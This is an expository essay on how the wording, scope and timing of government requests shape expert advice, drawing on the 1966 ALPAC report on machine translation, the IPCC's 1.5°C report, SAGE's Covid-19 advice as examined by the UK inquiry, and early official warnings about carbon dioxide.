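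The preface to ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) gives two possible grounds for funding research on machine translation. The research might be intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to an agency's work, or it might clearly promise early savings, much better performance or a way to meet an operational need. The committee decided that the agencies had mostly wanted practical results and judged the research by the second standard, which gave very little weight to a benefit that might arrive in twenty years.

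The committee then compared machines with the human translators the government could already hire, and found no shortage of translators. About 500 were looking for work through the federal employment service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. A government translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used only about 300 in an average month. The committee also suggested that scientists who often needed Russian papers could learn to read them, since studies indicated that learning to read papers in their own field took 200 hours or less.

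Another research institute compared readers of machine translations with readers of human translations. In physics, those who read unedited machine translations were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. When a person had edited the machine translation, these gaps shrank to 3, 11 and 13 per cent. In the earth sciences, editing reduced the comprehension gap only from 25 to 23 per cent.

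Machine translation did not save time or money either. The US Air Force's system took an average of 109 days to deliver a document, mostly because of editing, production and queues. The government translation service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. After eight years of work, a Georgetown University project still needed human editors to produce useful text, and the edited translations cost more and took slightly longer than ordinary ones.

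The committee also counted the time readers spent struggling with bad translations. With that time included, human translation was cheaper than unedited machine output if more than 20 people were going to read a document, according to John Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), a thirtieth-anniversary account of the report.

The members' definition of machine translation settled part of the answer in advance. It covered only useful text that a computer produced without any human translation or editing. They could therefore report that nobody had yet achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". Under a looser definition, they would have had to describe the Air Force's edited output as machine translation that worked slowly and badly.

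Hutchins writes that the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years, but warns against exaggerating its effect. The Georgetown project had received no money since 1963 and Harvard's had ended in 1964, while work at two other universities continued into the 1970s. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had projects.

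The committee had not meant to end all research on computers and language, but some feared that readers would conclude that it had. The published report therefore included a statement in which Pierce recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, which uses computers to study how language works.

Hutchins's main criticism is that the committee looked only at the needs of American scientists and government agencies, and in practice only at translation from Russian. Companies in an expanding world economy had wider needs. Research on handling several languages advanced in Europe and Japan while the United States neglected it.

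ALPAC did consider business to some extent. It estimated that commercial translation agencies did about $7.5 million of work a year, and that translators employed outside government cost perhaps another $2 million. But these figures measured what customers were buying at existing speeds and prices, not how much more text companies would want translated if translation became quick and cheap.

The committee did give its sponsors a fair answer on the matter they cared about most. Three government agencies had paid for research in the hope of practical results, and they were entitled to know that it had produced very few. The committee also stated its test openly in the preface. Hutchins himself accepts that it was right to be sceptical, because the translations were poor and did not seem to justify the spending. He also agrees with its recommendations for better translators' tools and more basic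 research in computational linguistics.

This defence justifies the committee's findings better than the scope of its inquiry, since the agencies had asked about the whole field. It also does not cover how others interpreted the report. The committee had found that machine translation was not worth the money to certain agencies in the mid-1960s, but the public and many scientists came to believe that the technology had failed for good.

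### The request for a report on 1.5°C of warming

A government request can also direct experts to a subject they have neglected. Before the Paris conference of 2015, small island states, which are especially exposed to rising seas, had pressed for a warming limit of 1.5°C instead of 2°C. More than 70 scientists took part in a two-year review for the United Nations climate convention. They found that 2°C was not a safe limit, but that the science on 1.5°C was "less robust", according to an account on the news site Deceleration.

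In Paris, governments invited the climate panel to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and the emissions paths that could keep warming within that limit. Because the panel only assesses published research, its authors depended on other scientists to produce enough studies by 2018.

The request gave those scientists a subject, a deadline and an audience. Climate modellers ran new simulations to separate the effects of 1.5°C from those of 2°C. Other teams worked out how quickly energy use and emissions would have to change to meet the lower limit. Livingston and Rummukainen (2020) use the episode in *Taking science by surprise* to examine the panel's role in organising research, which they say scholars had discussed less than its influence on policy.

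The finished report let governments compare two limits only half a degree apart. It projected, for example, that coral reefs would decline by 70 to 90 per cent at 1.5°C of warming and by more than 99 per cent at 2°C. Because the panel does not prescribe policy, it left governments to decide whether such differences justified the cost of meeting the lower limit.

The Paris goal would have attracted some of this research even without the request, though it is hard to say how much. By asking for paths consistent with 1.5°C, governments also directed attention to how the world might meet the goal and away from how likely it was to do so. This is one reason so many of the paths relied on carbon dioxide removal, although nobody had tested the methods on a large scale.

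### What makes a question narrow or widen an inquiry

The climate request concerned a single temperature, while ALPAC could have examined a whole field of research. Yet the climate request encouraged new studies, and ALPAC's report helped to discourage further research in its field. A broad question therefore does not guarantee a broad inquiry, and a specific one can lead experts to investigate something new.

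A question widens an inquiry when it adds an option or a consequence that experts would otherwise have left out, as the climate request did by including a little-studied limit alongside a familiar one. A test of success set in the question narrows the inquiry if it excludes something important. The requirement for "early" savings narrowed the machine translation inquiry because benefits that would take decades to arrive did not count.

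Some narrowing of the question is unavoidable and can be useful. An agency deciding next year's translation budget needs to know what machines can do next year. The danger is that people will use the answer to settle a larger question, such as whether a technology has any future. A sponsor can reduce that danger by publishing its request with the advice, so that readers can see which question the experts answered.

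The time experts have also affects their answer. Climate scientists had almost three years between the Paris conference and the report, long enough to carry out new studies. The Scientific Panel answered four days after Compton forwarded the Franck Report. At such short notice, experts can usually compare only the options that someone has already worked out. If a government asks modellers for urgent forecasts of the effects of a few pandemic restrictions, for instance, it may have no figures for the alternatives.

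A sponsor could guard against this by ending each request with a question about which important effects or options the request has missed. In the screening example, the committee would then have told the minister that early detection saved few lives. Advisers can also volunteer such information, as the Scientific Panel did in August 1945. But its members were among the most eminent physicists in the country, and a lesser-known committee that depends on a minister for its next request may find it safer to answer only what the minister asked.

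## When advisers guess what ministers will accept: SAGE in the Covid-19 pandemic

Advisers can also narrow a question themselves by guessing which answers a government would accept and neglecting the rest. In early March 2020, some scientists advising the British government on Covid-19 doubted that ministers would consider a national lockdown, so they were slow to work out in detail what one would achieve.

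Hallett (2025), chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, examined in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* how the governments of the UK's four nations sought and used scientific advice. She concluded that the British system worked well on the whole, but that advisers often received poor requests and did not always understand what the government wanted to achieve.

### SAGE and its subgroups

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) brings together scientists from universities, industry and government during a crisis. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, called its first meeting on Covid-19 for 22 January 2020. He co-chaired the group with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. SAGE met 105 times in just over two years, and more than 350 scientists contributed. Earlier emergencies had been short, and SAGE had not been designed to handle so much work over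 such a long period.

Subgroups did much of SAGE's detailed work. The modelling group, SPI-M-O, estimated how fast the virus was spreading and what different measures might do. SPI-B advised on behaviour, and a third group studied how the virus passed between people in shared spaces. NERVTAG, a health department committee on new respiratory viruses, stayed formally separate but accepted requests from SAGE.

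Vallance and Whitty carried SAGE's advice to ministers but reported very little back to SAGE. Edmunds (2023), in *First Witness Statement of Professor John Edmunds*, described them as "scrupulous" about not telling SAGE what ministers had discussed. Edmunds, an epidemiologist at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, attended 97 meetings of SAGE and 99 of SPI-M-O. Officials and an adviser to the prime minister attended SAGE as observers, mainly to listen and report back to their own offices.

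This arrangement let ministers discuss unpopular choices in private and protected the scientists from political pressure. It also left them with little evidence of the government's thinking beyond the requests they received.

### Who sent the requests, and what was wrong with them

In the first months, most requests for SAGE's advice came from the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the officials who support the government's emergency committee, COBR. In mid-March the government set up several ministerial groups to run parts of the response, and Vallance found it less clear how scientific advice reached them. In May the government replaced these groups with one committee for strategy and one for operations. A new Covid-19 Taskforce in the Cabinet Office took over the requests.

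Vallance told the inquiry that the government often asked questions "too granular for the evidence that was available", and that requests to model very specific policies overwhelmed SPI-M-O. Peter Horby, who chaired NERVTAG, found some requests from Public Health England too broad, and James Rubin, who chaired SPI-B, described some early requests as vague. Advisers often had to clarify or rewrite a question before they could answer it, which delayed the advice.

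Departments also sent requests straight to the subgroups instead of using the proper route. Catherine Noakes, an engineer who chaired the group on transmission in shared spaces, recalled Cabinet Office requests with "almost impossible timescales". Whitty thought it would have helped to have a central clearing house from the start, where senior scientists and policy-makers sorted the requests together.

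Modellers could not answer some questions with any model. Ministers also often confused forecasts, which estimate what will probably happen in the near future, with scenarios, which estimate what would happen if the government took a particular step. Someone has to choose that step before modellers can estimate its effect. In autumn 2020 the government used draft worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown. When events turned out differently, newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers for bad predictions, although the scenarios were not predictions.

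That summer, the Government Office for Science, which provides SAGE's secretariat, had worked with the taskforce on a new process for sorting and tracking requests. From December, Rob Harrison, the head of the taskforce, attended meetings of SAGE and SPI-M-O. He kept ministers' discussions confidential, but Edmunds found that his presence gave the advisers a better idea of what the government might consider. SPI-M-O also lent two of its members to the taskforce part-time.

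### Why lockdown was modelled late

Better-organised requests could not make up for the lack of clear aims. Hallett found that the government had not clearly stated its objectives or its "red lines", the measures it would refuse to take. She concluded that this made the advisers more conservative about which measures they modelled.

Modellers need some idea of policy because infections depend on how often people meet, which depends partly on what the government tells them to do. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, told the inquiry that he and his colleagues could not make a "policy-neutral model". If they did not know what the government might do, or when or why, they had to guess, according to openDemocracy's *Government’s pandemic modellers ‘weren’t given key policy information’*. They also did not know which outcome the government would count as a success.

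An invented example shows why the guess matters. Suppose 1,000 people have a new disease and each would normally infect three others. The example assumes that infections fall in proportion to contacts, and it ignores immunity. The table shows how many people would catch the disease in the tenth round of infection under three sets of measures.

| Cut in contacts | People each case infects | New infections in the tenth round |
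|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 1.8 | About 357,000 |
| 60 per cent | 1.2 | About 6,200 |
| 75 per cent | 0.75 | About 56 |

If the modellers think the government would never cut contacts by 75 per cent, they may study only the first two policies. Their figures would be correct, but the minister would see a choice between a fast-growing epidemic and a slow-growing one, and would not learn from them that a stricter policy could make the epidemic shrink.

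In early March 2020, Edmunds was unsure whether measures as radical as a lockdown were "politically acceptable", so, he wrote, "we did not spend as much time on them" as the advisers should have. The people who knew what ministers were discussing did not tell the advisers, who had no reliable way to check their guess about what ministers would accept. Ministers had less detail on what a lockdown would do than they could have had.

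The government then told the public that it was "following the science". Speakers used some version of the phrase at 15 of its 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April. Hallett criticised the phrase for hiding ministers' responsibility for their own decisions. The phrase also left out ministers' influence on the scientists, some of whom had chosen what to study partly by guessing what ministers would accept.

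Edmunds was writing with hindsight, and claimed only that uncertainty about the government's limits had "perhaps" made the modelling more conservative. Medley's evidence supports the broader point that advisers did not know the government's aims. This also happened outside SAGE. In Wales, Robert Hoyle, the head of the Welsh Government's science office, asked at his first advisory meeting what the strategy was. He was told it was essentially to reduce harm, and he never felt it became any clearer.

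The delay had other causes too. The data were poor, and Medley said that pre-pandemic planning had offered only one strategy, which was to let the epidemic pass in a single wave.

The inquiry estimated that locking down on or just after 16 March, a week earlier than the actual lockdown, would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England, cutting first-wave deaths by 48 per cent, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. The estimate came from modelling by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, objected that the inquiry had treated speculative modelling as historical fact. Even if the figure is right, it covers the whole delay, and ministers might have waited just as long if they had seen detailed results.

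### Freedom to start work without a request

The modellers could study a lockdown without permission. SAGE's subgroups could start their own work, and members of SPI-M-O often brought unrequested research to its meetings. Edmunds wrote that the vast majority of the work by his university's modellers was self-directed, and that they often chose it "in anticipation of likely future policies". A group that picks its subjects this way will give little time to a policy that looks unlikely.

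This freedom did produce valuable work. In February 2020 Edmunds's team applied for research grants to survey how many people each person met. The team's models relied on contact patterns from before the pandemic, which it expected to change as people became cautious or governments ordered them to stay apart. The survey began on 24 March, the day after the government announced the lockdown. A week later the team could tell SAGE that each infected person was probably now infecting fewer than one other person on average. Estimates based on data about the epidemic itself would not have been reliable for another three to four weeks.

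The team had therefore considered that a government might restrict contact by law. They had prepared to measure the effects of such a policy but spent too little time modelling it in advance.

Nicola Sturgeon, then First Minister of Scotland, asked for a separate Scottish advisory group because SAGE's advice was not specific enough to Scotland and her ministers could not question SAGE's scientists directly. Andrew Morris, a professor of medicine who chaired the resulting Scottish Government Covid-19 Advisory Group, estimated that the government had requested about 80 per cent of the group's advice. The group also gave unrequested advice eight times, on subjects from testing to how to communicate risk. Morris considered this freedom to go beyond the government's questions a strength of an independent group.

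The Scottish group had trouble learning how its advice was received. Gregor Smith, who became Scotland's interim chief medical officer in April 2020, attended only 8 of the group's 40 meetings that year. Several members told the inquiry that they did not know how officials presented their work to ministers, except when the group gave detailed briefings on single subjects. The group also had no members with direct expertise in health economics or ethics. It used its freedom to offer eight pieces of unrequested advice, but these do not show whether it raised options that ministers had dismissed.

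In Northern Ireland, ministers as a group could not put questions to the local scientific advisers. Scientific advice reached them only through the health department, and Hallett found no evidence that they had asked for the advisers' papers.

### The missing economic analysis

Whether a lockdown was politically acceptable depended partly on its economic cost, and the government had no good estimate of it. SAGE and SPI-M-O did not cover economics. The government relied mainly on the Treasury for economic advice, and when Covid-19 arrived, the Treasury had no model of how a pandemic would affect the economy.

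Clare Lombardelli, then the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told the inquiry that her department had modelled the effects of some individual decisions, such as how closing schools would affect parents' ability to work. It had not estimated how much a lockdown would reduce employment or output, or what the economic effects of not having one would be. Officials did not think they could describe an economy without a lockdown well enough, because there would have been more illness and death, and nobody knew how people would behave.

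This gap affected the advice to ministers. In September 2020 the government considered a short lockdown, or "circuit breaker", to slow the second wave. A briefing paper for the Chancellor called the lockdown's likely economic effects "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly", but did not analyse the economic effects of letting infections rise. In an October note on strategy, Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked for "some SERIOUS economic analysis".

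Officials discussed an economic version of SAGE in June 2020 but decided against it because they thought the Treasury had the necessary skills. Hallett judged their confidence to be misplaced, and the Treasury later accepted that it should have worked more with outside experts.

Hallett also recommended that the government try to build models that combine health and economic effects. Lombardelli considered a single combined model unworkable, although the inquiry heard evidence that it was possible. Such a model would be rough, since epidemiologists could not reliably predict people's behaviour either. But even a rough comparison would have given the Chancellor an estimate of what doing nothing might cost, which his September briefing lacked.

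### The dispute over consensus

SAGE gave its official written advice as minutes that set out a single consensus view. The practice goes back to Deirdre Hine's review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, in which she recommended that ministers receive one "unified, rounded statement of scientific advice".

Whitty said the aim was to give a central view of the science and indicate how far opinion or uncertainty spread around it, which did not require every scientist to agree. For example, when one team's estimate of the infection rate differed from the others, the modellers checked whether the team had used different data or assumptions. If the estimate held up, the group took it into account when stating its confidence in the advice. Medley estimated that reaching a consensus added at most two days.

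Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh and a member of SPI-M-O, thought that SAGE gave too little weight to minority views. He warned that giving ministers a single view leaves them with "an overly limited set of options" and so steers them along a particular route. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, replied in effect that a range of opinions would not solve this problem, because a prime minister who heard several would ask Whitty and Vallance which to believe and end up relying on one person's judgement.

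Whitty accepted that leaving minority views out of the minutes was a potential weakness, but pointed out that he and Vallance also described the range of opinion to ministers in person. Officials who had observed a meeting could also challenge the minutes, though Hallett was not sure they felt able to. She concluded that, on balance, the consensus approach had been effective. She also found that the minutes had given confidence levels only occasionally, and recommended that future minutes include them and explain the reasons for any uncertainty.

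Better minutes would help when scientists disagree, but not when they share an assumption that nobody thinks to question. Shared assumptions are more likely to go unquestioned in a small circle of colleagues. Leon Danon, another member of SPI-M-O, thought that modellers from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine dominated the group, and that a broader range of experts would have made its advice more robust. Vallance acknowledged that the organisers tended to invite scientists they already knew.

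Short minutes could also hide how worried the scientists were. Medley said that by the end of February it was clear that the epidemic would overwhelm the National Health Service, but openDemocracy reported that the minutes of SAGE's meeting on 25 February recorded only a need for worst-case planning. Edmunds described the early minutes as very sparse and thought some of the urgency might have been lost in summarising the science for ministers.

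At first, outsiders could not judge any of this, because the government published neither SAGE's minutes nor the names of its participants. David King, a former government chief scientific adviser, responded in spring 2020 by forming Independent SAGE, a group of scientists, to give public advice. Susan Michie, a behavioural scientist at University College London, told the inquiry that the secrecy was the main reason for forming it.

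Independent SAGE was self-appointed and could examine any policy it chose, but ministers had no duty to reply. The government published the first SAGE papers on 20 March and, on 29 May, the minutes of all the meetings held by then, after Vallance pressed for publication.

### The defence of SAGE

In its closing submissions to the inquiry, the Government Office for Science argued that SAGE was sound, that nobody had proposed a convincing alternative, and that other countries were exploring the model. Hallett broadly agreed. She found that SAGE had given high-quality advice under intense pressure and did not need fundamental change, though she listed the handling of requests among its weaknesses.

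GO-Science also denied that the scientists had neglected ways to control the virus. SPI-M-O produced a statement on possible measures on 3 February 2020, and SAGE discussed modelling of them the next day and again on 13 February. On 25 February, SAGE considered a package of measures that had a realistic chance of reducing the number of people each case infected to about one, along with advice that these measures would slow the epidemic but not halt it.

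This evidence shows that the advisers considered restrictions before March, but it is compatible with Edmunds's account. He was describing a lack of detailed work on a full lockdown, which is stricter than measures that slow an epidemic without halting it.

The two-metre rule is a better example of the system working as intended. In June 2020 SAGE advised that people one metre apart faced two to ten times the risk of people two metres apart. Ministers, not SAGE, weighed that risk against the losses to pubs and shops when they relaxed the rule later that month. The government's published review acknowledged both the extra risk and the economic reasons for the change.

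The government did not always ask SAGE for advice before announcing a policy. In July 2020 it announced Eat Out to Help Out, which gave discounts on restaurant meals, without telling SAGE or Vallance beforehand. GO-Science argued that the scientists could not give specific advice on a policy that ministers were developing in private. They had already advised that more indoor contact between households would increase the risk of infection.

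In October the government introduced three tiers of local restrictions in England without first asking SAGE for advice. It told Vallance and Whitty shortly beforehand, and Vallance warned in an email that cases would probably increase. The taskforce had been handling requests for months by then, but it could not help because the government had not made one.

The system worked much better in early 2021, when the government asked SAGE how to lift restrictions safely. Medley said the modellers now understood that the government wanted to avoid a major surge in infections over the next six months. They could therefore advise lifting restrictions slowly and in order, so that the effect of each step could be seen in the data before the next was taken. SAGE worked out that this would require about five weeks between steps. Matt Keeling, another modeller, thought good dialogue between scientists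 and policy-makers began only then.

Harrison's presence at meetings probably contributed to this, and it shows that officials can tell advisers about the government's aims without revealing ministers' private discussions. But by then the advisers also had much better data, and they had already seen the government order national lockdowns, so they no longer had to guess whether it would consider one.

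Edmunds did not want scientists and ministers to decide together. He argued that elected politicians must weigh scientific advice against economic and social effects, and that the public would trust the advice more if scientists gave it independently. He also said nobody could know whether joint meetings would have led to better or faster decisions, because Britain had not tried them.

### The inquiry's proposals and the government's response

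Hallett proposed four changes to how governments handle requests in a future pandemic. They should set up clear channels from the outset, and track requests and replies to prevent duplication. They should also refine, prioritise and screen requests, partly to identify any outside a group's remit, and give advisers a better understanding of their strategy and objectives. Separately, she suggested that advisers offer ministers a menu of options, and that senior officials tell advisers how the government used their work.

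Clear channels and tracking would have spared scientists like Noakes some of the duplicated and badly timed requests, with little risk to the advice. Screening is harder to judge because it would protect unpaid advisers from too many detailed questions, but someone would have to decide which questions mattered. Officials sorting requests in early March 2020 could have put a national lockdown at the bottom of the list for the same reason Edmunds did. Whitty's version is safer because scientists would help with the sorting and could object if an important question was dropped.

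More context could also do harm if it mainly told advisers what ministers would refuse. If ministers had told the modellers in early March that a lockdown was out of the question, the modellers would probably have spent even less time on it, yet the government announced one on 23 March. Advisers need to know what the government is trying to achieve, which is different from what it currently intends to refuse. A menu of options would help most if it included measures advisers expected ministers to reject, but Hallett did not specify this.

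The UK Government (2026) responded on 25 March to the inquiry's 19 formal recommendations, which did not include the four proposals on requests. It passed the report's other findings to policy teams "for consideration", so it made no specific commitment to tell advisers its aims or to change how it screens their work.

One formal recommendation was that a central taskforce should be responsible for requesting and drawing together advice. The UK Government replied that it had drafted plans for a pandemic taskforce in the Cabinet Office and tested parts of them in a national exercise in autumn 2025. The taskforce would give requests a clearer route from the start, but the government did not explain how those requests would be chosen or worded.

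Hallett also recommended that during an emergency governments routinely publish technical advice, including economic advice, and the minutes of expert groups, unless there is a good reason not to. The UK Government supported openness in principle and promised to try to publish SAGE's papers and minutes as soon as practicable. It left decisions about other advice to the government of the day. Neither the recommendation nor the reply covered ministers' requests for advice, so the public might still be unable to see them in a future emergency.

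The government had gone further in January 2025, in its response to the inquiry's earlier report on preparedness. According to Hallett, it proposed letting scientific advisory groups set their own agendas and arranging two-way feedback between experts and senior officials. SPI-M-O's members already had much of the freedom to set their own agenda in 2020. Feedback might have helped them more, because an official could have told them that their guess about lockdown was wrong, or at least that ministers had not ruled one out.

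## Why long-range issues are missed or left unasked

British planners had not considered a lockdown in the years before the pandemic, even though they had more time than the modellers who neglected the option in early March 2020. Chris Whitty told the Covid-19 Inquiry that he would have been very surprised if a scientific committee had considered such a drastic measure between emergencies, unless a senior politician or someone similar had asked it to. Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), on how well the United Kingdom had prepared for a pandemic, includes his evidence.

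Governments miss long-range problems in three ways that can look alike afterwards. A problem is unseen if no expert has recognised it. It is unasked if experts know about it but no sponsor has asked an advisory body about it. It is unheeded if a body has reported it but little or no action has followed.

Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons for about four decades, in refrigerators and later in spray cans, before the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in 1974 that these gases could damage the ozone layer. A minister in 1960 could not have asked about the danger, and an advisory body free to choose its own subjects would probably not have thought of it either.

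Each failure needs a different remedy. Basic research can reveal a problem nobody has noticed. If a problem is known but nobody has asked the advisory body about it, a wider mandate or the freedom to start its own inquiries may help. If a government has ignored a report, it needs to be required to reply, and someone needs to check what it did.

After a disaster, the people responsible have a reason to say that nobody could have foreseen it. Several witnesses and government departments described Covid-19 to the inquiry as a "black swan", a catastrophe beyond reasonable foresight. Hallett rejected this because other coronaviruses had recently caused deadly outbreaks of SARS, in 2002 and 2003, and later of MERS. Papers, minutes and requests from before a disaster are therefore better evidence of what people knew than their later recollections.

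### Why requests seldom reach distant problems

Officials usually request advice because their department has a decision to make. The Home Secretary asked about cannabis in 2007 because she had to decide which class it belonged in. There is often no decision to make about a long-range issue, and each year's delay in asking about it does little visible harm.

A long-range issue may also fall to no single department. Climate change affects energy, farming, transport and foreign policy, so officials in each department can reasonably expect another to take the lead. A department that asks for advice may become responsible for the problem and for the cost of solving it. British ministers also do not have to explain a decision not to ask. An official may fail to ask because they are overworked, without wanting to hide anything.

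A problem can also fall between the mandates of several bodies. Before 2020, NERVTAG covered only respiratory viruses, and not hypothetical future ones. Another group considered only diseases that pass between animals and people. The Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens advised on exposure to dangerous microbes, but its remit did not include looking ahead for new ones. An earlier panel had covered every emerging infection except pandemic influenza, but it no longer existed.

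Wendy Barclay, a virologist and member of NERVTAG, told the inquiry that she had assumed other groups were discussing the issues that hers was not. Peter Horby, who chaired NERVTAG from 2018, thought that an annual meeting between the committees' chairs and senior officials might have helped to find the gaps.

### The arithmetic of horizons

A body can also rank a serious danger low, without making any mistake, because its sponsor has told it to look only a few years ahead. Suppose a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The chance that it happens at least once is about 5 per cent over a five-year term and about 40 per cent over fifty years.

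The table compares this disaster with two others.

| Chance each year | Within 5 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 4.9 per cent | 18.2 per cent | 39.5 per cent |
| 3 per cent | 14.1 per cent | 45.6 per cent | 78.2 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 67.2 per cent | 98.8 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent |

The middle row uses the health department's figure for an influenza pandemic. Officials based it on the three pandemics of the twentieth century and gave it to Matt Hancock when he became health secretary in 2018. By that figure, a pandemic was unlikely during any one minister's time in office but likely during a citizen's lifetime.

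If the bottom row is a local flood, a body looking five years ahead will find it about fourteen times as likely as the 1 per cent disaster, while one looking fifty years ahead will find it only two and a half times as likely. Both figures are correct, and which one the body finds depends on whoever chose the horizon.

Taking harm into account solves part of this problem. If the rarer disaster would do a hundred times as much damage as the flood, it would do five times as much on average each year, whatever the horizon. British risk assessments considered harm as well as likelihood. But a scenario had to reach a minimum likelihood to be included, and a short horizon makes that harder for a rare disaster.

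The horizon also affects whether prevention looks worthwhile. Suppose the rarer disaster would cost £1 billion, or an average of £10 million a year, and a barrier that prevents it costs £100 million and lasts fifty years. The barrier looks like a waste of money over five years, when it saves an average of £50 million, but over fifty years it saves an average of £500 million. Even if the government treats each year's savings as worth 3.5 per cent less than those of the year before, the fifty-year total is about £235 million.

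All these calculations assume that the danger stays the same from year to year. A problem that builds slowly may have almost no chance of causing a disaster in the next five years, even though prevention would be cheapest then.

### Carbon dioxide in 1965 and 1979

An early official warning about carbon dioxide reached an American president in a report about pollution, *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965). The President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of scientists who advised the White House, produced it. A sub-panel led by the oceanographer Roger Revelle spent 23 pages on carbon dioxide, which it called "the invisible pollutant". Ten other sub-panels covered subjects such as sewers, solid waste and pest control. The report could include carbon dioxide because it defined pollution broadly, as harmful changes to our surroundings that result from human activity.

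Revelle's group had good data on carbon dioxide levels. Measurements in Hawaii and at the South Pole showed that the amount in the air had risen by 1.36 per cent between 1958 and 1963. About half of the carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels was staying in the air. The group estimated that by 2000 the amount would be 14 to 30 per cent higher than in the nineteenth century, depending on how fast fuel use grew. Using 25 per cent as a working figure, it calculated that the rise could warm the Earth's surface by 0.6°C to 4°C, although it thought the method probably overstated the effect.

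By 2000, carbon dioxide had risen about 30 per cent from its nineteenth-century level, the baseline used in the report. This was at the top of the group's range. Bay Planning Coalition's *LBJ and Roger Revelle 1965 Special Message* (2015) describes the estimate as on target because the amount rose by 15.5 per cent, but that figure counts only the rise since 1965.

In its conclusions, the group called for decades of further measurement and better computer models of the atmosphere. It also called for research on ways to offset the warming, such as scattering reflective particles on the sea, which might cost about $500 million a year. It did not propose burning less fuel. President Lyndon Johnson published the report and asked departments how they could deal with the problems it described, but his covering letter did not mention carbon dioxide.

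No policy to limit fossil fuels followed the warning, but the government did much of what Revelle's group had asked for. The measurements continued, and federal scientists kept improving their models. Nobody followed the report with a request about energy, and President Richard Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, so it could not keep returning to the subject.

In 1979 Frank Press, President Jimmy Carter's science adviser, asked the National Academy of Sciences a narrower question. Several studies had by then concluded that more carbon dioxide would warm the Earth. According to the abstract of the National Research Council's *Carbon dioxide and climate*, the White House science office wanted an independent assessment of the studies' scientific basis and the certainty of their results. The report is usually called the Charney report, after Jule Charney, the meteorologist who led the study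 group. According to his preface, the group had to identify the main premises behind the understanding of the question at the time, assess the uncertainties and summarise what scientists knew for policymakers.

Charney's group met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, that July. It estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by about 3°C, according to a newsletter of the time quoted by the history site All Our Yesterdays. According to the archive Climate Files, the group considered clouds and the movement of heat into the oceans but could find no overlooked effect that would reduce the warming. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board responsible for the study, warned in the foreword that the oceans would slow the visible changes, so a government that waited to see them might act too late.

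The narrow request produced an accurate answer. The Conversation's *40 years ago, scientists predicted climate change. And hey, they were right* credits the report with four decades of successful predictions. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was still 3°C.

But the White House had asked only whether the science was sound, not how quickly the country could use less coal and oil or what that would cost. The group answered the scientific question well in 1979. The instruction to write for policymakers gave it some room to raise the policy questions too, but its members were experts on the atmosphere and oceans with no special knowledge of energy policy, and those questions went unasked.

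Congress soon raised the policy question, calling in 1980 for a wider study. The academy committee that completed the study in 1983 recommended more research rather than an early move away from fossil fuels. Even when an advisory body is asked about policy, it may advise waiting.

### British pandemic planning before 2020

Britain's failure to prepare for a pandemic like Covid-19 is harder to classify. The government had expected a pandemic for years and consistently described pandemic influenza in its risk assessments as the most serious civil emergency the country faced. But the assessments included only one other kind of outbreak, a new infectious disease on a much smaller scale.

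Each of the two diseases had a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of events for officials to plan against. In the 2019 assessment's scenarios, an influenza pandemic would kill 820,000 people and make half the population ill, while the other disease would kill 200 people and harm another 2,000. The assessment did not cover a new disease, other than influenza, that could spread as widely as influenza.

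The smaller scenario came from expert advice. In February 2013 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens advised that a new outbreak resembling SARS was likely, but added that it could not yet estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The health department ignored this warning and based its scenario solely on SARS. Hallett called this a significant error, because the scenario implied to planners that a new disease other than influenza would not spread far enough to become a pandemic.

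Nobody then asked the committees to fill the gap. Andrew Pollard, who chaired the government's vaccination committee, told the inquiry that as far as he knew the department had never asked it to consider pandemics other than influenza, although it could have. Horby said the department set most of the content of NERVTAG's meetings, with "no expectation or explicit encouragement" to look further. Barclay said requests filled the agendas, leaving members no time to think about the unexpected. Scientists already knew what SARS and MERS could do, so the question of a coronavirus pandemic was left unasked rather than missed.

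Jonathan Van-Tam, who chaired NERVTAG from 2014 to 2017, defended this way of working, saying that a committee should answer the requests it receives and keep to its brief, and that departments should think more carefully about the remits and questions they set. Whitty preferred an "80/20 rule", under which committees would spend most of their time on the government's questions and about a fifth on subjects it had not raised. Hallett agreed with Whitty.

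Van-Tam's approach relies on officials to notice what they have not asked, but they were short of time. Katharine Hammond, who from 2016 to 2020 ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which compiled the risk assessments, said it did not realistically have the capacity to plan for several kinds of pandemic. The Secretariat also had to prepare for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal, and Hammond told the inquiry that less urgent work was "set aside" when emergencies piled up.

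Other weaknesses also went unheeded. Governments across the United Kingdom ran exercises between 2003 and 2016 to test how they would handle an outbreak. These repeatedly exposed the same problems, including with testing, contact tracing, border controls and hospitals' and care services' ability to cope with a surge of patients. In 2013 Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister, David Cameron, that officials used the national risk assessment inconsistently when deciding how to prevent disasters. He repeated the point to officials twice in 2014, and told the inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record".

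Planners may not have thought of a lockdown. George Osborne, Chancellor from 2010 to 2016, said that nobody had thought such a policy possible until China introduced one in 2020. Hallett could not establish whether the gaps in planning generally arose because nobody had thought of them. She concluded that either this was the case or no one had persuaded enough other people to act.

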